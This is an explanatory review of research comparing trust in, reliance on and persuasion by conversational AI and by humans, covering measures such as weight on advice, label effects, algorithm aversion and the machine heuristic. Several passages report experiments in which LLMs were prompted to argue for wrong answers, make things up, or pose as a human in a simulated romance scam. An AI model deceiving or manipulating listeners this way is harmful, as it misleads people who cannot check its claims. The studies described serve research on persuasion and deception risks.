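# Trust in Conversational AI Compared With Trust in Humans in Adversarial Settings

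## What does it mean to trust a speaker who may be working against you?

Conversational AI is software that can hold an open-ended conversation in ordinary language. Most of it now runs on large language models (LLMs), which are trained on very large amounts of text. People go to it for advice, explanations and company. But a chatbot can also do jobs in which the speaker wants something from the listener, such as arguing a political case, collecting a debt or running a scam. Over the past few years, psychologists and computer scientists have compared chatbots with people in the same kinds of roles, looking at how far listeners believe them and go along with them.

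Some evidence suggests that listeners are more guarded with machines than with humans, as one would expect. Participants in *Label Over Logic?* (2026) gave commenters an average trust rating of 3.69 when they were labeled "human" and 2.93 when they were labeled "AI". In *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions*, Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2025) pooled 146 studies comparing people's responses to human and artificial partners (chatbots, virtual characters, robots). On average, people rated the artificial partners as less competent and less likeable.

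In several recent experiments, AI was more persuasive than humans. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants answered questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them by text with an advisor, either another participant or the LLM GPT-5. The advisor had instructions to argue for a particular answer, right or wrong. Participants ended up agreeing with the LLM in 83 percent of conversations and with human advisors in 65 percent. The gap was wider, at 83 percent against 50, in first conversations where the advisor disagreed with the participant and had no track record to influence them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders on questions of British policy. The AI shifted participants' views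 more than any group of humans did, including 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition.

The meta-analysis by Zhou and colleagues makes this harder to interpret, because it found no overall difference in trust between machines and humans. Hedges' g, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation, was −0.11 for reported trust and −0.02 for trust shown in behavior. Neither is statistically distinguishable from zero. But the meta-analysis included only studies in which the machine performed about as well as the human partner. The newer experiments did not require such a match, and GPT-5's messages to participants were about four times as long as the human advisors'. So people may have no special faith in machines, and the machines' advantage may come from how they talk. Testing that idea requires separating several things that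 the word "trust" covers.

### Adversarial settings

An adversarial setting is a conversation in which the speaker's goal may conflict, to varying degrees, with the listener's interest in believing what is true or doing what is good for them.

The mildest case is a persuader who has been assigned a side. Hackenburg and colleagues fixed the policy stance before each conversation, and the persuader had to try to raise agreement with it whatever its merits. Jones and colleagues assigned answers at random, so their human advisors argued against their own first answer in 48 percent of conversations. The assigned side may still be right, so a listener who refuses to be moved by such a speaker will reject good arguments along with bad ones.

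Some speakers have interests opposed to the listener's, as with a debt collector and a borrower, or two negotiators. A debt collector can be truthful throughout, including about the balance and the due date, and the borrower can still lose by agreeing to a repayment plan that suits the lender better. Doubting the collector's facts doesn't protect the borrower, who needs to consider whose interest the plan serves.

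The deceiver, at the far end, tries to make you believe something false or hides who is speaking and why. Some LLM advisors in the Jones experiments argued for the wrong answer every time, under a prompt that explicitly allowed them to make things up. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) simulated a romance scam in which an LLM posed as a human friend.

Limited evidence suggests that opposition by itself changes how people respond to a machine. Zhou and colleagues found that people were more satisfied with artificial partners than with human ones in oppositional interactions (g = 0.49, from only six studies), but found no difference in cooperative ones. However, being satisfied with an opponent is very different from trusting one.

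### Trust, reliance, compliance and attitude change

Zhou and colleagues define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party without being able to monitor them. It is an attitude, usually measured by questionnaire. Reliance is a behaviour, measured by how far a person's decision moves toward the advice they received, whatever they say about the advisor. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) also distinguishes trust from reliance, as does most research on human factors. Compliance means doing what the speaker asks, such as installing an app or donating. Attitude change is a shift in what the listener believes or favours, measured for instance on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

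Suppose a borrower gets messages from a lender's chatbot that she would not trust with anything. She still relies on its figure for her outstanding balance because she has no better one. She does not comply with the demand for payment, and she still thinks the fees are unfair. A researcher who measured just one of trust, reliance, compliance and opinion change would get quite a different picture of the chatbot's power depending on which one they measured.

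In the second Jones experiment, people also relied on a speaker they doubted. Participants never learned the correct answers, but those whose LLM assistant had argued for the wrong answer on four consecutive questions rated it as wrong more often than participants with a consistently correct assistant rated theirs (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale). On the fifth question, it still persuaded 89 percent of them, against 90 percent for the consistently correct assistant, so their doubts had no visible effect on their decisions. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (Pal, Duddu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in interviews with eight graduate students, who thought human teachers more trustworthy but took their questions to AI because it was available at 2 a.m. and nobody would judge them. Eight interviews prove little about students in general, but these reasons are plausible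 and don't depend on thinking the AI reliable.

Persuasion and reliance can also respond differently to the same features of an AI. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), neither the AI's warmth nor its tailoring to the listener's context had a detectable effect on reliance, in contrast to the results for persuasion. In every condition, between 38 and 44 percent of participants switched from approving to rejecting after talking with the AI. Hackenburg and colleagues ran a separate experiment with real donations because, in earlier work, effects on attitudes had not predicted effects on action.

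### Weight on advice

For numerical estimates there is a standard measure of reliance, the weight on advice:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose someone guesses that a city has 400,000 inhabitants, and an advisor then says 600,000. If she revises her guess to 500,000, the average of the two figures, the weight she gives the advice is 100,000 / 200,000 = 0.5. The weight is 0 if she stays at 400,000 and 1 if she adopts 600,000. It can also fall outside that range. If she moves away from the advice, to 380,000, the weight is −0.1.

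*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) explains why the distance between a person's final answer and the advice can be a misleading measure of trust. If the advice is 600,000, a person who started at 590,000 and stayed there ends up as close to it as a person who moved there from 400,000. The first person gave the advice a weight of 0, and the second gave it a weight of 0.95.

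*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) shows that if people weight estimates in proportion to how precise they think each one is, a listener who puts a weight of w on advice thinks it is w / (1 − w) times as precise as her own guess. A weight of 0.5 means she thinks the two are equally precise, and a weight of 0.75 means she thinks the advice is three times as precise.

The measure is unreliable when the advice is close to the first guess, because the denominator is then tiny. With a first guess of 400,000 and advice of 401,000, a revision to 405,000 gives a weight of 5. Averages can also mislead, since a mean of 0.5 may come from everyone moving halfway to the advice, or from half the participants ignoring it and half adopting it fully. *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2021) therefore reports separately how often people changed their answers and how far they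 moved.

When a question has only two possible answers, researchers can't measure how far a listener's answer moved, so they count switches. Some people would switch just because they were guessing. Jones and colleagues allow for this with a baseline of (1 − c) / 2, where c is the participant's confidence in the first answer. Someone with 20 percent confidence would switch by chance 40 percent of the time, and someone who was certain never would. A raw success rate of 60 percent is therefore much stronger evidence of persuasion when listeners began confident.

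### Who is speaking, and who the listener thinks is speaking

When people rely more on a machine than on a person, the cause may be the machine's behavior or the listener's beliefs about machines. The speaker can be a human or a machine, and the listener can believe it is either one, which gives four combinations. The reliance scores below are invented for illustration.

| | Listener believes: human | Listener believes: machine |
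|---|---|---|
| Speaker is human | 50 | 42 |
| Speaker is a machine | 62 | 54 |

The label effect is the change caused by believing the speaker is a machine when the message stays the same. It is −8 across either row. The behaviour effect is the change caused by what the machine says and does, whether the listener thinks it is a human or a machine. It is +12 down either column.

Many experiments fill only two of the cells: a human whom the listener knows to be human, and a machine whom the listener knows to be a machine. With these numbers, such an experiment compares 50 with 54 and finds that people rely slightly more on machines. This is correct for the combined effect of behaviour and label, but it doesn't separate the two. A behaviour effect of +4 with no label effect would give the same result as a behaviour effect of +30 with a label effect of −26. The distinction matters in practice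 because telling people what they are talking to will change how much they rely on it if their reliance depends on the label, but will change little if it depends on the behaviour.

Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), in *AI can help people feel heard*, separated the effect of receiving a reply from an AI from the effect of believing that an AI wrote it. Participants received replies from a human or an AI, and the labels identifying the source were sometimes false (Labroots, 2024). AI replies made people feel more heard than human ones, but believing that a reply came from an AI made them feel less heard. An experiment that compared only correctly labelled AI and human replies could have shown a gain, a loss or no difference, depending on which effect was larger.

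Other designs isolate one effect and leave the other alone. Participants in the romance-scam simulation believed that both of their partners were human, so that comparison stays within the left-hand column and can show only a behaviour effect. In an experiment on more than 1,500 Americans that Hedrih (2026) describes in *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages*, the text stayed the same and only the stated author varied, which can show only a label effect. It found none. (When people do give more or less weight to advice because it supposedly comes from an algorithm, the literature speaks of algorithm appreciation or algorithm aversion.)

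Jones and colleagues told participants in their human-against-LLM experiment nothing about who the advisor was. Still, 94 percent of those who talked to the LLM correctly judged it to be an AI, and only nine people took it for a human, so the experiment was not a pure test of behaviour. Among those with a human advisor, 53 percent thought it was an AI, and the two groups were about equally persuaded (51 and 47 percent). This suggests that the label mattered little, but the evidence is weak because those beliefs were not randomly assigned. Participants formed them during the same conversation that did or did not persuade them.

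### What listeners check

Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argue in *Epistemic Vigilance* that humans have a set of mental mechanisms for guarding against misinformation from others. Vigilance in their sense is compatible with trust and opposed only to blind trust. They compare it to walking through a crowd, where keeping half an eye on where everyone is going lets us trust strangers not to bump into us.

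Some of the checks concern the source. A reliable informant has to be competent, meaning that she has genuine information, and benevolent, meaning that she intends to share it. Both depend on topic and circumstance. For example, a friend's word on Japanese prints may be good except when she is selling one. Other checks concern the content. Understanding a statement brings related beliefs to mind, and a conflict with those beliefs is a reason for doubt. The listener then has to give up either some confidence in the speaker or some of the old beliefs. A speaker who expects resistance can overcome it by offering reasons that let the listener reach the conclusion from things he already accepts, without relying on the speaker's word.

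Some psychologists think people are more credulous than this. Daniel Gilbert and colleagues found that distracted participants tended to remember statements as true even when the statements had been marked false, which suggests that people believe a statement before they doubt it. Sperber and colleagues reply that the statements were about the meanings of Hopi words, which didn't matter to the participants, and that the effect disappeared in later experiments where it mattered whether a statement was false.

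A machine could undermine each of the checks. Maynard (2026), in *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse*, argues this for the two source checks. Fluent speech on a hard subject is some evidence of a person's knowledge because it is difficult to produce, but an LLM is equally fluent when it is wrong. Patient helpfulness suggests good will in a person because it takes effort, but an LLM can be patient without effort. The machine also has no visible stake, such as a commission or an election to win, which is what usually makes people suspicious. *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans* (2025) adds that people who distrust the humans available to them may turn to AI because they see it as neutral. That inference is wrong in an adversarial setting, since whoever deployed the machine may have a large stake.

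Maynard offers this as a hypothesis, and the evidence for the competence part is mixed. If fluency alone determined perceived competence, people should rate machines as highly competent, but in the studies that Zhou and colleagues pooled, they rated machines as less competent (g = −0.46). However, the gap was much larger for physical robots than for virtual agents, and some of the studies date back to 2003, long before machines were fluent. Maynard also acknowledges that vigilance is partly learned, as it was when people learned to discount advertising, so any mismatch may shrink with experience.

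Listeners can check the content of a claim only if they already know something relevant. People often consult an LLM because they lack that knowledge, and Jones and colleagues consistently found that the less confident participants were to begin with, the more easily the advisor swayed them. In the policy conversations, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (r = 0.05) with listeners' sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

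### Calibration

Whether a person relies too much on a source depends on how often that source is right. Calibration is the match between the person's reliance and the source's accuracy. Someone who relies heavily on an accurate machine is well calibrated, and so is someone who ignores an inaccurate one.

Matching trust to an advisor's average reliability is not enough. Suppose an advisor is right on 70 percent of yes-or-no questions. A listener who accepts its answers 70 percent of the time, at random, will be right only 58 percent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), which is worse than if she accepted every answer. To beat 70 percent, she has to tell the good answers from the bad. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) makes the related point that a person's general impression of a system does not show whether they were right to accept its advice in a particular case.

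A track record predicts a speaker's next answer only if the speaker's aims stay the same, and an adversary's aims may change. In their third experiment, Jones and colleagues had every LLM assistant argue for a wrong answer on the final question, which the participant had already answered correctly with high confidence. Participants who had learned the correct answer after each earlier conversation had sensibly adjusted their trust to their assistant's record. Among them, those with the best reason to trust their assistant were misled most often. An assistant with a perfect record talked 67 percent out of their correct answer, compared with 21 percent for an assistant that had always been wrong.

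## Do people trust advice more when they are told it comes from a machine?

One possible explanation for the machines' advantage in the experiments by Jones and Hackenburg is that people give more weight to words they believe come from a machine. Psychologists were studying this effect long before chatbots could argue. The machines in their studies were mostly statistical formulas that made forecasts from data, which is why researchers call them algorithms. For years, researchers assumed that people distrust algorithms.

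### Aversion after seeing a mistake

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) examines why people often prefer a human forecaster to a formula, even though formulas predicted human health and behaviour about 10 percent better than people did across 136 earlier studies. In the first of its five experiments, 361 people played the part of an admissions officer and forecast how well real business students had done. A statistical model built on the same kind of application data that participants saw also made forecasts. Some participants first watched the model forecast the results of 15 students and learned the true result each time. Others made 15 forecasts themselves, saw both sets of forecasts, or skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine a bonus of up to $10.

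People who had seen the model perform were less likely to bet on it, although it was the better bet in every experiment. Human forecasts had 15 to 29 percent more error than the model's in the admissions task, and 90 to 97 percent more in a second task, ranking US states by their number of airline passengers. Of the 741 participants who saw both the model's and the human forecasts, 610 saw the model do better. Even these people chose it less often than participants who had never seen it perform, though the difference could have been due to chance in one of the four experiments that allowed the comparison.

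The shift was smaller than the term "aversion" suggests. In the largest experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues looked separately at participants who thought the model was more likely than they were to make a perfect forecast. In this group, 63 percent of those who had not seen the model perform bet on it, compared with 55 percent of those who had.

Part of the reason may be that people at first expected far too much of the model. Participants in that experiment who had seen no forecasts thought the model would rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got 6. They also overestimated themselves, expecting 17 and getting about 2. But seeing the model's errors lowered confidence in the model in all four experiments that tested this, while seeing a human's larger errors lowered confidence in the human in only one. Participants also thought humans were better at learning from mistakes, so they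 may have expected a person to fix an error.

This kind of aversion depends on feedback. The participants who showed it saw the true answer after every forecast, which rarely happens to someone discussing politics or a medical worry with a chatbot. In the same experiments, participants who got no feedback mildly trusted the machine. In the admissions task, those who had seen no forecasts rated their confidence in the model at 3.04 out of 5 and in themselves at 2.70.

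### The same advice under two labels

The model and the humans in those experiments made different forecasts, so the experiments didn't isolate the effect of the label. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) kept the advice identical and changed only its description. In their first experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, received the advice "163 pounds" and guessed again. The figure was the average guess of 415 earlier participants. Some people read that it was an average of past participants' estimates and others that an algorithm had calculated it from such estimates, both of which were true.

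The average weight on advice was 0.45 for the algorithm and 0.30 for the people. If those weights reflect perceived precision, participants treated the algorithm's advice as about 0.8 times as precise as their own guess and the people's advice as about 0.4 times as precise. They therefore saw the same number as nearly twice as precise when they were told it came from an algorithm. The gap was similar when participants forecast the chart positions of songs (0.37 against 0.21) and even when they predicted whether one stranger would find another attractive (0.38 against 0.26). Before seeing the results of the attraction experiment, 119 researchers predicted, on average, that participants would give the human advice more weight.

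Logg and colleagues point out that their findings are compatible with those of Dietvorst, because their participants never saw the algorithm err. They also thought that some apparent aversion to machines was really attachment to one's own opinion. To test this, they reused the airline task without any feedback. Eighty-eight percent of participants chose to base their bonus on the algorithm when the alternative was another participant's estimate, compared with 66 percent when the alternative was their own.

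The effect was much weaker among experts. When 301 online participants and 70 US national security professionals made estimates and forecasts, the online participants gave more weight to advice labelled as an algorithm's, while the professionals gave little weight to advice from any source. Because the professionals ignored the advice labelled as an algorithm's, their forecasts were less accurate than those of online participants who received it. The label therefore seems to matter most to people who don't think they know the subject, who are also the least able to check the advice.

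People can give an algorithm's advice more weight than a person's and still use it far too little. In a further experiment with 671 people, the "algorithm" averaged 314 people's guesses and the human advisor was one person picked at random. Participants would have done best to adopt the algorithm's estimate outright (a weight of 1) and to average their own estimate with the person's (a weight of 0.5). They gave the algorithm a weight of only 0.34 and the person 0.24. None of the advice came from a source with a reason to mislead, so the experiments can't show whether people would still give an algorithm more weight if the source did have such a reason.

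### The kind of task

Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019) proposed in *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* that people's reaction to an algorithm depends on what they want it to do. The attraction experiment may fit this proposal, even though romance is hardly a mathematical subject, because it asked people to predict a stranger's taste. A person might accept a formula for that but refuse one for choosing her own partner. Boston University's *Algorithm Appreciation* describes a similar suggestion, that people may welcome algorithms when deciding for others and resist them when deciding for themselves. This can't be the full explanation, because the participants who preferred the algorithm in the airline task had their own money at stake.

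*AI aversion or appreciation?* (Qin and colleagues, 2025), the largest test of the idea, is a meta-analysis of 442 effects from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. Coders rated whether people see AI as more capable than humans in each decision context and whether the task seems to call for personal treatment. People preferred AI only where it seemed more capable and personal treatment seemed unnecessary (d = 0.27, on the same scale as Hedges' g), and they preferred humans in all other contexts (d = −0.50).

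MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* reports that people tend to prefer AI for forecasting a product's sales or estimating a painting's age. They resist it for diagnosing skin cancer or recommending films, where AI can perform as well as people but the task feels personal. People can also see the same task differently, as when a recruiter considers CV screening impersonal but the applicants don't.

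According to the supplement to Qin and colleagues' paper, how analytical or emotional a task was did not predict where appreciation occurred. This counts against the common intuition that people accept machines for logical tasks but not emotional ones. Results in the supplement also varied widely among the favourable cases. With outliers removed, 80 percent of new results should fall between −0.14 and 0.67, so a new study of a suitable task could easily find no appreciation.

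On this account, the label should help a chatbot that answers science questions, as in the Jones experiments, but hurt one that acts as a confidant or negotiates somebody's debt. This is an extrapolation, because Qin and colleagues did not specifically study adversarial settings.

### Why the meta-analyses seem to disagree

Two other syntheses appeared in 2025, and their headline results look different. *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) found that consumers were mildly averse to AI on average, while Zhou and colleagues found no significant difference in trust. Positive numbers in the table favour the machine.

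| Synthesis | What the studies compare | Data | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qin and colleagues | Preference for AI or a human in a given task | 442 effects, 82,078 people | 0.27 in favourable tasks, −0.50 in others |
| Zehnle and colleagues | Consumers' responses to AI | 440 effects, 76,142 people | −0.21 |
| Zhou and colleagues | Responses to machine and human partners that perform equally well | 468 effects, 146 studies | −0.02 for trust in behaviour, −0.11 for reported trust, −0.65 for prosocial behaviour |

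Qin and colleagues' results hardly disagree with Zehnle's. Qin and colleagues' supplement splits the unfavourable tasks into three groups, with averages of −0.43, −0.36 and −0.47. Only 106 of the 406 effects come from the favourable group. Weighting all four groups by their number of effects gives an overall average of about −0.23, close to Zehnle's −0.21. This calculation is crude, but it suggests that both teams measured the same mild aversion and that Qin's team then broke it down by task.

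The gap between these two and Zhou comes partly from which outcomes they measured. Zhou and colleagues analysed each kind of response separately and found that people's lower opinion of machines did not carry over into their behaviour. For behavioural trust, the interval ran from −0.16 to 0.12, and a Bayesian analysis strongly supported no difference. For reported trust, the same analysis could not rule out slightly lower trust in machines. A broader category that included taking a partner's advice also averaged almost exactly zero. A synthesis that combines opinions of machines with behaviour towards them will therefore find more aversion than one that looks at behaviour alone. Qin and colleagues' results complicate this a little, because they found stronger appreciation in attitudes than in behaviour.

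Results also depend on how a study compares machines with people. Zhou's performance-matched partners could differ only in voice and appearance, which comes close to testing the label alone. Many other studies ask people to imagine dealing with a machine, and people seem to judge machines more harshly when they only imagine them. Participants who read a description of the encounter rated the machine as a much worse partner than a human on qualities such as empathy and rapport (g = −0.71), but there was no significant difference when participants interacted in real time (g = 0.08). Zehnle and colleagues likewise found that aversion shrank as studies became more realistic.

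Most of the studies tested older machines. The newest articles in Qin and colleagues' meta-analysis date from 2022. Zhou and colleagues searched for studies in February 2024, and no study of generative AI met their criteria. Zehnle and colleagues covered two decades and found that aversion had faded to nearly nothing in the most recent years. The drop was clearest in judgments of performance and competence, as one would expect if people were noticing that the machines had improved. An average over twenty years is a poor guide to how people treat an LLM today, and the trend points more towards the label having no effect than towards it having a large positive one.

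Prosocial behaviour is the exception to the generally small differences. People shared less with machines in games where they could divide money as they liked, and adapted less to a machine's point of view in joint tasks. They also felt less guilt towards machines and behaved less morally towards them (g = −0.38). The prosocial estimate rests on only nine studies, but their results were consistent. A speaker who relies on the listener's kindness or sense of obligation, such as a fundraiser or a creditor, would probably be less persuasive after admitting to being a machine. Luo and colleagues found a loss of this kind in sales calls.

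### Labels on persuasive messages

In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) tested the label on political arguments, which are designed to change people's minds and so are very different from advice about a man's weight. This is the experiment that Hedrih described. The researchers chose four policies on which most people have no firm views: geoengineering, drug importation, salaries for college athletes and the liability of social media platforms. They had the LLM GPT-4o write one message on each, corrected its factual errors by hand, and recruited participants online in July 2024. Each of the 1,601 participants in the analysis rated their support for one policy from 0 to 100, read the message about it, and rated their support again. One group read that the author was "an expert AI model", another that it was "a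 policy expert", and a third saw no label.

Gallegos and colleagues found that the messages moved opinions by 9.74 points on average. Of the people who saw a label, 92 percent believed it, but the AI label made almost no difference to how far opinions moved. The shift was 1.04 points smaller with the AI label than with the human label (95 percent interval for the difference, −2.89 to 0.80) and 0.11 points larger than with no label (−1.73 to 1.96). There were also no significant differences in how accurate people thought the message was or how willing they were to share it.

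Despite the finding of "no effect", these intervals don't exclude a penalty of nearly 3 points for the AI label, which would be about 30 percent of the message's effect. They leave very little room for a bonus: 0.8 points at the top of the interval, or 8 percent of the effect. Leaving out participants who disbelieved their label moved the estimate to −1.82 points, just short of statistical significance, and older participants did react worse to the AI label than to the human one (−3.13).

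Both labels presented the author as an expert, so the experiment provides little evidence about a plain "AI-generated" tag, or about an AI compared with an ordinary person. The messages were also factual and carefully argued, a style that may persuade readers whoever the author is. The experiment did not test a label telling readers that the author was trying to persuade them.

Other experiments have found that labels lower people's ratings of content. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) found that the label made people doubt even true headlines and headlines written by humans, because readers assumed that AI had done all the work. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) also found lower perceived accuracy, but limited effects beyond that. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg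 and colleagues, 2025) found that labeling an image as AI-generated also reduced belief in what it implied, by 0.21 to 0.25 standard deviations. Images are a special case, though, because a synthetic photograph of an event is no longer evidence that the event happened, whereas the quality of an argument for paying college athletes doesn't depend on who wrote it.

Labeling information as AI-generated can also make readers worse at telling true from false. The Debrief reported an experiment in which disclosing AI involvement made correct information seem less credible and misinformation seem more credible.

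All of these messages were static, and conversation may differ. Gallegos and colleagues cite work by Boissin and others in which talking to an LLM reduced belief in conspiracy theories whether or not people thought they were talking to an AI. The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes an experiment by Ballot and colleagues in which an LLM discussed COVID-19 conspiracy theories with 554 people. The LLM reduced their belief more when they thought they were talking to a human. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* summarises a meta-analysis by Huang and Wang of 121 experiments, in which AI and human persuaders did equally well at changing attitudes and behaviour, but AI did worse at changing what people said they intended to do. None of these results suggests that an AI persuades better because people know it is an AI.

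### How much of the machine's advantage can the label explain?

If an AI changes people's views on policy more than a human does, the AI label probably explains none of the difference. The best available estimate of the label's effect on political persuasion is slightly negative, and even the upper end of the interval is far too small to explain how a machine could beat champion debaters.

The label could have more effect on factual questions, which are impersonal and which many people think AI is good at answering. The human advisors in the Jones experiments were also ordinary participants, the kind of rival against whom Logg's algorithm did best. Suppose listeners' readiness to switch answers follows a bell curve, and a human advisor persuades half of them, as in the first conversations where advisor and participant disagreed. Adding Qin's 0.27 standard deviations would raise the success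 rate from 50 to about 61 percent, and adding the 0.42 that Logg found for the weight-guessing task would raise it to about 66 percent. GPT-5 reached 83 percent, so by this rough calculation the label might account for between a third and a half of the gap between GPT-5 and the human advisors.

That estimate is generous because it is based on effects from bare numerical advice and from the tasks most favourable to machines. The Jones data weakly suggest a smaller effect, since persuasion hardly varied with whether participants believed their human advisor was an AI. Even on the generous estimate, at least half of the machine's advantage on factual questions has to come from something it does in the conversation.

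## Do people assume that a machine has no motive to mislead them?

Labelling a speaker as a machine can change several beliefs about it, some of which may raise trust while others lower it. A borrower may think a machine is less able to understand her circumstances but also less likely to be after her money. These beliefs could cancel out, leaving the label with no overall effect on trust. In an adversarial setting, the belief about motive matters most, because people usually defend themselves against a salesman or a campaigner by remembering what he wants.

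### How suspicion protects a listener

To guard against being misled, a listener infers what the speaker wants, gives his words less weight if he would have said them whether or not they were true, and then decides.

Suppose a householder thinks there is an even chance that her boiler needs replacing. A disinterested engineer would be right 80 percent of the time, while a salesman would recommend replacement whatever the boiler's condition. If a visitor recommends replacement, she should be 80 percent sure he is right if she knows he is the engineer, but only 60 percent sure if he is equally likely to be the salesman. If an AI as accurate as the engineer recommends replacement, and she sees only a 10 percent chance that it would do so regardless of the boiler's condition, she should be about 75 percent sure. But if the company running the AI sells boilers and has set it up to always recommend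 replacement, she should still think the chance is 50 percent.

A listener who suspects that a speaker has a motive to mislead discounts only the claims she has to take on trust. An assumption that machines have no such motive should therefore add most to a machine's credibility when listeners can't check its claims.

A mental shortcut that the communication researcher S. Shyam Sundar named the "machine heuristic" could lead people to assume that a machine has no motive to mislead them. People who think they are dealing with a machine assume it has the qualities they associate with machines, such as objectivity and freedom from bias, and judge what it tells them accordingly. The shortcut covers more than motive, since people may also expect a machine to be accurate.

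### Bad offers and private confessions

Some of the older evidence comes from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other either accepts or rejects the split, leaving both with nothing if she rejects it. *The Neural Basis of Economic Decision-Making in the Ultimatum Game* (Sanfey, Rilling and colleagues, 2003), a brain-scanning study, found that players rejected low offers more often when they came from a person than when they came from a computer. Perhaps a low offer from a computer doesn't look greedy. But players also had less reason to give up money to punish a computer, which has nothing to lose, whatever they thought of its motives.

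The difference doesn't always appear. *Agency matters! Social preferences in the three-person ultimatum game* added a third player who received a share but had no say. Responders accepted 53 percent of the computer's offers and 52 percent of the human ones. When an offer was unfair only to the responder, the median acceptance rate was 29 percent for computers and 33 percent for humans. The medians differed noticeably only when an offer was unfair to the third player alone, at 67 percent for computers and 52 percent for humans, and responders varied widely.

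Garvey, Kim and Duhachek (2022), in *Bad News?*, found a similar leniency among consumers. When an offer was worse than expected, such as a return taxi ride that cost three times as much as the outward one, people were more likely to buy and more satisfied if the offer came from an AI than from a human. When the offer was better than expected, they responded more favourably to a human. According to Garvey and colleagues, consumers infer neither selfish nor kind intentions from an AI's offer, so they don't punish it for a bad offer or reward it for a good one. In line with this, people responded better to a good offer from a humanlike robot than from a more machinelike one, because the humanlike robot seemed to have stronger intentions.

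These consumers knew the price, so nobody was deceiving them about it. They were more lenient toward an unfavourable deal, and their situation was closer to a borrower's than to that of someone hearing a false claim.

People also seem more willing to reveal things to a machine. Pacific Standard's *I'd Never Admit That to My Doctor. But to a Computer?* describes an experiment by Gale Lucas and colleagues in which people answered questions from a virtual human, a computer-generated interviewer. The researchers gave the 239 participants (Hatmaker, *Study shows you're more honest with a virtual doctor*) different accounts of who they would be talking to. Those who believed they were talking only to a computer disclosed more and reported less fear of doing so. Lucas and colleagues attribute this to the sense that "no one is observing or judging". Feeling free from judgment is different from assuming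 that a machine has no motive to mislead, and the interviewer wasn't trying to convince anyone of anything. Still, a scammer seeking private information would benefit from the same openness.

The idea that people turn to AI because they distrust other people comes from *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans*, which is much weaker evidence. Fifty-five students at a Colombian university chose a guide for each of 30 situations, from finding out when the light bulb was invented to wanting revenge. The options were an AI chatbot, a voice assistant, a peer, an adult or a priest. Students chose adults 35 percent of the time and the chatbot 28 percent. For three situations in which the chatbot was popular, the researchers trained models to predict who would choose it, and lower trust in priests, peers and adults predicted that choice.

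The predictions were poor. Given one student who chose the chatbot and one who didn't, the models would have correctly told them apart 54 to 63 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The models scored above 0.86 on average precision, the measure the paper emphasises, but that measure is high whenever most people make the same choice, and students chose the chatbot about 74 percent of the time in situations of this kind.

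Even a strong correlation wouldn't show that distrust of people makes machines look neutral. The students had to choose somebody, so those who ruled out priests and adults would tend to choose the chatbot more often, whatever they thought of it. A third factor, such as religious belief, could also affect both trust in priests and willingness to consult software. To show a causal effect, researchers would have to make randomly selected participants distrust a human adviser and see whether they then relied more on a machine.

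### Hearing the other side from a machine

Political arguments allow a closer test, because people expect their opponents to have an agenda. *Receptive to AI* (Lu, Tormala and Duhachek, 2025) reports four experiments with about 2,100 participants. In each experiment, participants all read the same argument against their own position, and the researchers varied only the supposed author.

In the first experiment, on universal healthcare, participants suspected ChatGPT of a motive too, only slightly less than they suspected another participant. They rated the author's intent to persuade at 5.17 when they thought the author was ChatGPT and 5.59 when they thought it was another participant. They also thought ChatGPT was less biased (4.14 against 4.64). The gap in persuasive intent was larger when the human author was an expert, who presumably had a professional position to defend, with ratings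 of 5.26 for ChatGPT and 6.54 for the expert.

Participants in later experiments were more receptive to arguments from an AI than to the same arguments from a social media influencer or an advocacy group. Those who read an argument about gun control from an AI also felt warmer toward the people who disagreed with them (40.5 versus 36.0 on a feeling thermometer). But influencers and advocacy groups are unusually suspect sources, so these results don't show that people would be more receptive to an AI than to a neutral human. Participants in the healthcare experiments also thought the AI was more informative, which alone could have made them more receptive. Tormala points out in *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* (Walsh, 2025) that the research did not depend on whether the information was accurate, so the same openness could help misinformation spread.

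*Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) looks at an earlier stage, whether people will talk to the other side at all. The researchers measured how much more willing partisans were to talk to an AI opponent than to a human one by having them trade off the conversation against the unpleasant task of reflecting on death.

People may be willing to listen without changing their minds. Lu and colleagues describe their evidence on attitude change as preliminary. Other researchers who compared AI and human-expert labels on factual corrections wrote in Tech Policy Press that people still preferred the human expert.

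### The same debunker as a machine and as a person

If people discount human arguments because they suspect an agenda, an AI should lose persuasive power when it passes for a person. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 955 people who held a conspiracy theory or another belief that experts reject. GPT-4o tried to reduce their confidence in that belief over two rounds of conversation. Some participants thought they were talking to an AI and others to an "expert", and the researchers also varied whether GPT-4o wrote in a humanlike tone.

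Confidence fell by about 10 points out of 100 for conspiracy theories and 5 for the other beliefs. Neither the label nor the tone made a detectable difference. Boissin and colleagues conclude that the facts and evidence persuaded people, and that a human who could present the same material as calmly would be as persuasive.

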